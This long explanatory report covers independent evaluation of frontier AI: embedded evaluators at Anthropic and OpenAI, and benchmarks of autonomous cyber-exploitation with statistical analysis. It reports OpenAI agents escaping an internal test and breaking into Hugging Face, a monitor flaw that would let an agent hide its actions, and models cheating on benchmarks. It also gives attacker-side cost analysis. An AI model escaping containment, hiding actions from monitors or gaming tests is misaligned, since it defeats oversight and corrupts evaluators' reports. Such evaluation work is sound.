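The main argument for outside testing is that the evaluators have less to gain from a launch. A company's own testers may be honest and still want to believe that a model they have worked on for months is ready. Outsiders are also more likely to question assumptions that everyone inside the company shares. In March 2026, a METR researcher tested part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses.

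Outsiders may also know things the company doesn't. The three SecureBio scientists who questioned GPT-5.5 had 36 years of laboratory experience between them. A government institute can consult officials who know from secret intelligence what particular attackers want and are able to do. The American centre describes its evaluations as unclassified, however, so they may not draw on such intelligence.

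The case against relying on outside evaluators is mostly that their access is limited. A company can advertise that independent experts tested its model even if they had only one checkpoint for a week, and readers may think the experts approved the whole launch. Limited access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because an evaluator with little time or information may not discover that a fault in the test caused an alarming result.

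Companies have their own reasons for limiting access. AI companies worry that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Evaluators might do this unintentionally, since many test several companies' models and could carry over what they learn about how each one works. Even the word probabilities available with grey-box access can reveal details of a model's size and design. Companies may also fear lawsuits and bad publicity if outsiders uncover something improper.

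For misuse testing, the more serious danger is that secrets could reach attackers. An evaluator who studies a safety filter in detail learns how to get round it, and notes on this would help a criminal who stole them. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out an attack. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues call leaks by evaluators unlikely and point to protections that other industries use, including temporary accounts, records of every file opened, supervised reading rooms and background checks.

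OpenAI's approach to Astra suggests it also thinks the benefits can outweigh the risks. It gave the four red-teaming organisations their extra information through a testing connection it controlled, and asked them to submit their attacks so it could reproduce and fix the weaknesses.

A company that lets evaluators work on its own computers in its own building can show them sensitive systems without sending anything outside, so keeping evaluators at a distance does not always protect secrets better. This is one reason some researchers want to put evaluators inside companies.

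### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators have access similar to an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in its offices. Interest in these assessments grew after OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing a finished model through an external connection would not have revealed whether OpenAI could contain its own agents.

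In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no such commitment.

The September documents left most of the terms open. Charnock, Williams and their co-authors, several of them at the research organisation GovAI, recommend that assessments run continuously and cover at least how the company monitors its internal agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. They say that evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that the company should give a reason whenever it refuses a request. They also recommend that evaluators publish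 detailed reports at least every three months and keep control of the text.

These recommendations do not give evaluators the power to stop a release. A named senior employee would have to respond to their findings, and the company would publish a plan for acting on the recommendations it accepts. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. Later, they could also take the worst cases to a government agency if the company's own procedures had failed.

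Most of this concerns what AI agents do inside the company and relates only indirectly to misuse by customers, but the same access could help with misuse testing. For example, Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could later examine how a company protects its model weights. That protection matters because a thief could remove the safeguards from stolen weights, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

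The early pilots were small. One METR researcher spent three weeks on the Anthropic review in March. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

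METR and Redwood also each assigned one researcher to a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA, they found several new weaknesses, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

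After the September promises, Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's assessment fee and its other business with Anthropic both give it a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

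In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access roughly comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. This is the closest of the arrangements to what Amodei promised. UA.News describes METR as the only evaluator so far in Anthropic's highest tier. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's company sells security services and he offers no measurements, but his objection is reasonable because six people will have to choose which parts of the company to leave unexamined.

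OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each will have its own focus. Goodfire, for example, will study the models' internal workings, and Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. The evaluators can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling an accord it signed at the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge.

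The publication terms have improved since the summer, though they still differ.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators may publish | What the company may have removed | Can they tell readers about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot block | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design | Yes, and it can dispute them |
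| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Two reports, including questions it could not assess | Confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule about conversations with staff. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

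The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks. It also makes it harder to report problems that employees know about but have left no written evidence, which are among the things an evaluator goes inside a company to find. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, finishing around mid-March 2027 if it started when the agreements were signed.

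## How independent organisations test autonomous exploitation of software

Exploiting software means using a flaw in it to gain access or control that its owner has not granted. An attacker first has to find a flaw, for example by reading a database program's code until they notice that a certain request makes it overwrite its own memory. At this point, they can only crash the program. They then have to turn the crash, usually in stages, into a way to run their own commands on the server. Attackers seldom want access to just one server, so they also have to chain steps together, for example by finding a password stored on the first server and using it to log in to a second machine, which leads to a third.

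Exploitation is autonomous when a person gives the model only a target and a goal, and the model does the rest. If a person also steers the search, the result is weaker evidence of what an unskilled attacker could achieve.

### The ladder of tests

Evaluators use four main kinds of test, which come progressively closer to a real attack.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must do | How evaluators verify success |
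|---|---|---|---|
| Single exercise | A small system with a deliberate flaw | Exploit the flaw and recover a hidden string, or flag | Software compares the string with the right answer |
| Known vulnerability | Real software in an unrepaired version, with details of the flaw | Build a working exploit | Software checks what the exploit can do |
| Cyber range | Access to a simulated network | Chain many steps to reach a distant goal | Milestones along the route, then the goal itself |
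| Real product | Current software or hardware with no planted flaw | Find its own way in | A check on the goal, sometimes with expert review |

Single exercises take little effort to mark, but a model can submit a correct flag without exploiting anything. CAISI, the American centre, analysed models' attempts at Cybench, a public set of 40 exercises. It found that OpenAI's models had used solutions from the internet in four cases, three involving GPT-5 and one involving o3. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded a write-up of the challenge and submitted the flag it contained.

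ExploitGym, a set of 869 known vulnerabilities, makes this kind of shortcut much harder. OpenAI, which ran it on GPT-6 Astra, says each flag is new, so the model can't have seen it before. The model works offline and must retrieve the flag by running code on a separate machine. Another AI model then judges whether it used the intended flaw. An incomplete exploit receives no credit.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives models partial credit. It covers 41 past flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Software checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary commands. A model that runs arbitrary commands gets full marks for that flaw.

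Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that the model had memorised some old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to run its commands. The marking software correctly recorded that the commands ran, but the score overstated Astra's ability to work from the flaw in the task. OpenAI therefore built a second test set from 20 V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and used two zero-days.

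Verification is harder when the model also has to find the flaw. In SEC-bench Pro, which has 183 vulnerabilities in browser software, the model submits a small program meant to trigger one of them. The marking software runs the program against the faulty version, a version with only that flaw repaired, and the latest version. If the program works on the faulty version but not the repaired one, the model has probably found the right flaw. OpenAI nevertheless decided that the public marking software could not reliably trace the cause of a failure, and added an AI agent to audit the model's work.

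When evaluators test real products, they have no list of correct answers. They can check that the model reached its goal, but an expert may have to confirm that the target was set up like the product people use, as in OpenAI's browser test.

### UK AISI's exercises

UK AISI had 95 single exercises in April 2026 and 96 by the summer. They cover skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code), cryptography, and attacks on websites. AISI groups them by the experience a person would need: a technical background with little security knowledge, one to three years in security, three to ten years, or more than ten. AISI keeps a 70-task version for comparisons with older models, and only eight of those tasks are in the hardest group.

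Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI published results for GPT-5.5 at the end of April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its expert-level score as 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. These figures don't show which model was better, because the gap between the models was less than three points, while Mythos Preview's score differed by more than four points between the two reports.

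AISI also uses the exercises to calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest. By this method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above the trend, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* could not establish by how much. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI needed longer tasks to measure such models.

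### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent must map the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. The agent uses Kali Linux, a version of Linux that includes security-testing tools.

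The route has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones so that evaluators can compare models that never reach the end. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test how an attacker would get in from outside. AISI planted the weaknesses that make up the route, which guarantees that a route exists. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, and a larger budget would probably have raised the scores.

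In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16 steps. GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts in its April test. Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck among the simulation's office computers, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

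AISI's May figures were higher. Anthropic had given it a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that partners also received this checkpoint. AISI changed GPT-5.5's result from its April figure to 3 of 10 without explaining why. A quoted result for either model is therefore ambiguous without the month.

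Other models have since caught up. In July, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. It solved The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. By then, four publicly available closed models had solved the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

### What ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but its true success rate may not be 30%. The true rate is the share of attempts that would succeed if AISI could repeat the test indefinitely. A model with a true rate of 15% or 50% could also succeed three times in ten by chance.

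A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, it runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in only about one set of ten attempts in 40. Three or fewer successes would be about as rare if the true rate were 65%. The intervals below use this method and assume the attempts are independent.

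| Model and date | Range | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5, April | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
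| Kimi K3, July | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank most of these models. Even the rise from 3 to 6 successes between the two Mythos checkpoints could be luck. If two equally good checkpoints had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the split would be at least as uneven as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, which the older one never did, so the evidence that it was better is stronger than this calculation suggests.

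The average step reached can be more informative than the number of complete successes, because every attempt contributes to it. In the joint test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. A gap that wide is harder to attribute to a few lucky attempts, though a proper comparison would also have to account for how much each model's attempts varied.

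Evaluators can narrow the intervals by running more attempts. With 12 successes in 40, the observed rate would still be 30%, but the interval would shrink to about 17–47%. However, even a thousand runs of The Last Ones, a single simulated network, would not show how a model would do on a network with different weaknesses.

### What a success costs

An attacker may care less about the success rate than about the cost of one success, which is easy to estimate:

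Expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

A model that succeeds in one attempt out of four needs four attempts on average, so each success costs about four times as much as one attempt.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, a model with a 30% success rate would cost about $283 per success. If its true rate were 65%, the cost would fall to about $131, and if it were 7%, the cost would rise to about $1,214. These figures are illustrative, because neither Opus model was known to have solved the range by April. Even the highest is below the $2,000 cost of 20 hours of human work at $100 an hour.

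A model that rarely succeeds can still be useful to an attacker, especially if it is cheap to run. AISI estimates that an attempt using the same number of tokens would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that did poorly on The Last Ones. If such a model succeeded once in a thousand attempts, each success would cost $1,190 on average, but an evaluator who ran ten attempts would have a 99% chance of seeing no successes. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%.

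Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims, and a criminal who wants ransom money may not care which attempts succeed. Against 500 similar companies, a model with a 2% success rate would break into ten on average.

The calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequence for the attacker beyond the computing used. In a range, evaluators reset the network and start again. A real company might notice the first attempt, block the attacker and repair the flaw, which would make every later attempt less likely to work. Repeated attempts also wouldn't help an attacker whose model can't get past a particular defence at all.

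### The American centre's comparisons

The American centre, CAISI, has used similar tests to compare Chinese open-weight models with American ones. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives results on ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult exercises that the centre put together from a training platform at Arizona State University. The figures are percentages with standard errors.

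| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

A standard error measures how much a score might vary by chance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is far too large to be due to chance, but GPT-5.5's lead of 4.9 points on CTF-Archive could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of that difference is about 3.9 points. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February.

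The centre switched off the American models' outer safeguards but left in place the refusals that all the models had learned in training. These refusals may have lowered some of the scores.

The joint test of Kimi K3 shows why evaluators need more than one kind of test. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, all of it from partial credit. It built no exploit that ran arbitrary commands for any of the 41 flaws, whereas the leading models did so for 20 on average. Yet it finished The Last Ones once. Attacking V8 requires deep knowledge of one complicated program, while finishing The Last Ones requires working patiently through many planted weaknesses. A model may therefore fail one kind of test and still pass another that looks closer to a real attack.

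### A range with no planted route

AISI built harder ranges after models had finished The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Around the start of October, it resumed most of its testing after a pause to strengthen security, which its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results from AISI's hardest range so far.

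Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The company's Windows computers are split into three separately managed groups, for corporate work, administration and research. The model starts with access to the network but no account in any group. The model must take control of the research computers by recovering the hash, or scrambled form, of the main administrator's password.

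AISI planted no route to this goal, but GPT-6 Astra and a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached it in every completed run. Runs that broke off early do not count as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol never reached the goal. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, which by the method used above is compatible with a true rate of 74% or more.

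Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Antipov, that was the fastest run, and it cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what an attacker would spend.

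The models attacked the network by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide might improve them. AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker.

Other details made the range easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Real companies make such mistakes too, so the attack still counts as a success, but the models skipped a stage that AISI had meant to test. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections, including one for login details, because they did not work well on the simulated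 machines.

### Irregular's tests on real products

A simulated company is still the evaluators' own creation. Irregular went further in its tests of GPT-6 Astra by including real software and hardware. It used three sets of tests:

- FrontierCyber has 226 challenges involving current products. The model receives a goal whose completion Irregular can verify, with no planted flaw and no prepared route.
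- CyScenarioBench has ten long attack scenarios in which the model must plan, adapt and recover from its mistakes.
- The Atomic Challenges are 22 shorter tasks in attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading detection.

Irregular sorts the FrontierCyber challenges by the difficulty it predicts. Overall, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

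| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

With this many challenges, chance is unlikely to explain the overall improvement. The 95% intervals, about 32–44% for Astra and 11–20% for Sol, do not overlap. Astra also scored higher than Sol on CyScenarioBench and the Atomic Challenges, though the gain was smaller on the Atomic Challenges, where Sol was already strong.

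The difficulty levels are less reliable. Scores should have fallen from one level to the next if Irregular had predicted difficulty accurately for these models, but Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra solved a larger share of the Hard ones than of the Medium ones. Irregular may have misjudged which challenges a model would find difficult, or the levels may contain different kinds of product. A result such as Astra solving 39% of Hard challenges therefore depends heavily on how Irregular chose and labelled them.

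Astra solved none of the Elite challenges, but there were only seven. If it could solve 20% of such challenges, it would fail all seven about one time in five. The result still suggests that Astra can't solve most challenges of this kind under Irregular's test conditions.

Some of the challenges can be solved by exploiting a known vulnerability in a realistic setup, so the 86 successes do not amount to 86 zero-days. But Astra did find several zero-days that Sol had missed. One was in a widely used open-source database, and Astra built an exploit for it that could run commands on the server. Irregular reproduced the flaw in several versions, including the latest. An attacker who could connect to a vulnerable server could have used the flaw to reach its data.

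Two other discoveries were more limited. Astra ran its own code inside a common browser, but Irregular had disabled the sandbox that would normally contain it, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them, but the device would have to be running such an app already.

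Irregular estimates that a successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token for both models. An attacker with a fixed budget could then expect about three times as many successes on these tests.

Irregular concludes that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems" because the model can consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets. It adds that none of the successful attacks was against a fully hardened target.

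### Defenders, detection and hardened targets

No human defender opposed the models in any of AISI's published range tests. The Last Ones has no defensive tools and does not penalise actions that would trigger an alert, so an agent's score does not depend on whether it avoids detection. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but no security team to respond to incidents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours. Staff monitoring a company's network would have had that long to notice the intruder and cut off its access, but AISI did not test whether they would succeed.

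There is little evidence on how well models avoid detection. In Irregular's Atomic Challenges, Astra averaged 52% on evasion tasks and Sol averaged 51%, although Astra was much better at finding flaws. Models may therefore be improving faster at breaking in than at staying hidden, but this inference is based on part of a set of only 22 tasks. A range with real defenders would test evasion more directly. In April, AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

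Irregular's finding on fully hardened targets is difficult to compare with OpenAI's successes against a hardened browser and operating system. Neither organisation has published enough detail to tell whether OpenAI's targets would have met Irregular's standard. OpenAI also gave Astra internet access, while Irregular kept its tests off the public internet.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. But the network was small and had none of the cloud services, everyday users or forgotten old machines that most companies have. Some would give an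 attacker more ways in, while others, such as a cloud provider's monitoring, might make an attack harder.

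## What small and narrow task suites miss

Specialists have to build a cyber range such as Zero Energy, and a model spends many hours on it, so many of the scores in system cards come from suites of shorter tasks. A suite may have only a few dozen tasks, each testing one skill. Faults in a suite can give a capable model a low score or a weak model a high one, and the same test can have both kinds of fault.

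### Saturation

Two sets of capture-the-flag tasks have become too easy for OpenAI's models. After the models had solved most of the first set, OpenAI chose 63 harder public challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had seldom solved, even with a lot of computing. Three releases later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them. A successor can gain at most 3.3 percentage points, however much better it is. OpenAI retired both this set and CVE-Bench, a collection of flaws in web applications, when it evaluated GPT-6 Astra.

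Irregular's results for Astra show how much a nearly saturated suite can conceal. The figures are average success rates.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Astra scored 15 points higher than Sol on the short vulnerability tasks, which was the largest gain possible, so the result doesn't show whether Astra is only just good enough for these tasks or far better than they require. On the long scenarios, Astra scored 32 points higher than Sol, out of a possible gain of 73.

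Long scenarios also magnify small gains in reliability. Suppose a scenario has eight equally hard steps, and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at 85% of steps will finish about 27% of its attempts, and one that succeeds at 94% will finish about 61%, more than twice as many. Irregular's scenarios are less uniform, and they also require planning and recovery from mistakes, which short tasks hardly test.

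Gains on the short suite are small enough that ordinary variation could hide them. In the earlier GPT-5.6 system card, Irregular's figure for Sol in vulnerability research was 91%, not 85%, which would reduce Astra's gain to nine points. Sol had also solved all 22 short tasks at least once, while Astra solved 20, so the older model looks better by that count. A changed harness or chance could explain these differences. Sol's average on the long scenarios was almost the same in both reports, at 28% and 27%.

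A harder suite may help only until models solve nearly all of it. OpenAI introduced SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, in the Astra system card. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. When accuracy is this high, evaluators can still compare how many output tokens models use, and Astra used about a quarter as many as Sol.

### Contamination

Public software flaws come with patches, technical discussions and sometimes working exploits, all of which can end up in a model's training data. A test built from such flaws may measure memory more than skill. OpenAI suspects this happened with Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, where the model once succeeded by using a flaw it had memorized instead of the intended one.

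A perfect score is also easier to reach than it sounds, because a model has five attempts at each of the 41 flaws and needs only one success per flaw. A model that succeeded in only 60% of its attempts at each flaw would still have about a two-in-three chance of scoring 100%. Gooding adds in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model receives the flaw, its patch and debugging tools. A perfect score is therefore not evidence that Astra could break into any browser without this help.

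Memory can't explain all of Astra's lead over Sol. OpenAI's replacement set used flaws from June to August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra was still well ahead while using far fewer output tokens. Astra used two zero-days there instead of the intended flaws, but these didn't exaggerate its skill as recalling an old flaw had, because finding a new flaw is harder than the task OpenAI had set.

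A set like this stays out of training data only until developers release a model with a later cutoff. Private tasks can last longer, and SRE-Bench uses 19 privately written programs in 262 versions. But a model that can solve one version of a program may solve the others easily, so the 262 results provide less information than results from 262 unrelated tasks would. Outsiders also can't check private tasks for mistakes.

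Contaminated scores can still be relevant to misuse. A model that has memorized a working attack on an old flaw could help someone use it against a company that never installed the patch. But the score is misleading as a forecast of how the model would do on flaws that weren't in its training data.

### Too few tasks, and too few long ones

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used 15 cyber-range scenarios and counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of them and the newer GPT-5.4 passed 73%, a drop of one scenario. A model with a 10% chance of success per trial would fail all 16 about 19% of the time, so luck could easily decide whether it passed a scenario.

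Results from UK AISI's expert-level exercises are similarly imprecise. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% on a single attempt and GPT-5.4 solved 52.4%, with margins of error of about 16 and 19 points respectively.

Adding more short tasks would narrow the margins of error but wouldn't show how a model handles long ones. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's exercises that take an expert eight hours or more, but that result is compatible with a true success rate on such tasks as low as 54%. To estimate a time horizon for a model this good, evaluators have to extend a curve beyond their longest tasks. METR has the same problem with its software tasks and treats estimates above a certain length as unreliable.

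Evaluators can write longer tasks, but the work is slow. Measuring human completion time on a task of about 40 hours means paying an expert for a week, and one expert's result is weak evidence of how others would do.

### Weak elicitation

Evaluators limit the tokens, turns or hours a model may use, partly to control costs. A model that runs out of budget gets the same failing mark as one that never found a workable approach. OpenAI cites UK AISI's finding that raising the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. If this is a relative gain, a model that averaged 10 steps with the smaller budget would average about 16 with the larger one. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

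The same thing happens on shorter exercises. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate, about 5.4 points per doubling, another 25 points would require a budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

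An evaluator who keeps an old, small token budget so that scores stay comparable can also miss some of the progress between models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares ten models on 71 of AISI's exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving at that limit. Newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, nearly doubling the usual maximum budget added only 0.3 points.

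The harness matters as well as the budget, because a long attempt can produce more text than a model can take in at once. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant details.

AISI recommends that evaluators report their limits and check whether scores are still rising when testing stops. Evaluators can also calculate the cost per success at several budgets. This cost is high with a small budget because the model rarely succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible guide to how much to spend.

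A single 50-million-token attempt cost AISI around $10 on average and always less than $60. But at the average cost, five attempts at each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,550 for one model with one harness.

Better elicitation also makes suites saturate sooner. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's researchers said that removing the token cap would raise success rates too high for them to calculate reliable time horizons. A small token budget can therefore hold scores down and make a suite look more useful than it is.

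### Broken tasks and cheating

A task may be broken because a missing file makes it impossible, or because the marking software rejects a correct answer that differs from the one it was given. The best model in the GPT-5.5 system card scored 5.8% on a set of 20 problems from OpenAI's own research and engineering work. OpenAI later stopped using the set after finding that some problems could not be solved under the test conditions. If five of the 20 had been impossible, for example, even a perfect model could have scored only 75%.

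Other faults raise scores by letting a model cheat, which means getting credit without doing the work the evaluators meant to test. METR's results for GPT-5.4 initially implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from cheating. When METR counted only legitimate successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

The choice made an even larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure credits Sol with work it didn't do. The lower figure may understate Sol's abilities, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if no shortcut had been available. METR did not consider the result a robust measure of Sol's abilities.

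Cheating is harder to define in hacking tests, since attackers also look for ways in that nobody intended. In its cyber tests, UK AISI recorded attempted cheating in 12% of Sol's samples and 15% of GPT-5.5's. Evaluators can judge whether such a shortcut is evidence of danger by asking whether it would exist outside the test, as a badly configured router might but a file containing the answers would not.

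Test designers can block some shortcuts. *ExploitBench* (2026) describes software that marks each exploit by running it several times, with the program's memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that relies on memory addresses copied from one run will fail on the next. The software also disables functions that read or write files during marking.

But designers can overlook faults in their own systems. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) audits tests for AI agents and describes a database task in AgentBench whose software had far more control over the host computer than the task required. Excessive permissions rarely spoil a test by themselves, but they make other faults more serious. Even with better marking software, evaluators still need to read what the model did, which is how METR found the problem with GPT-5.4's score.

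### From single steps to a whole attack

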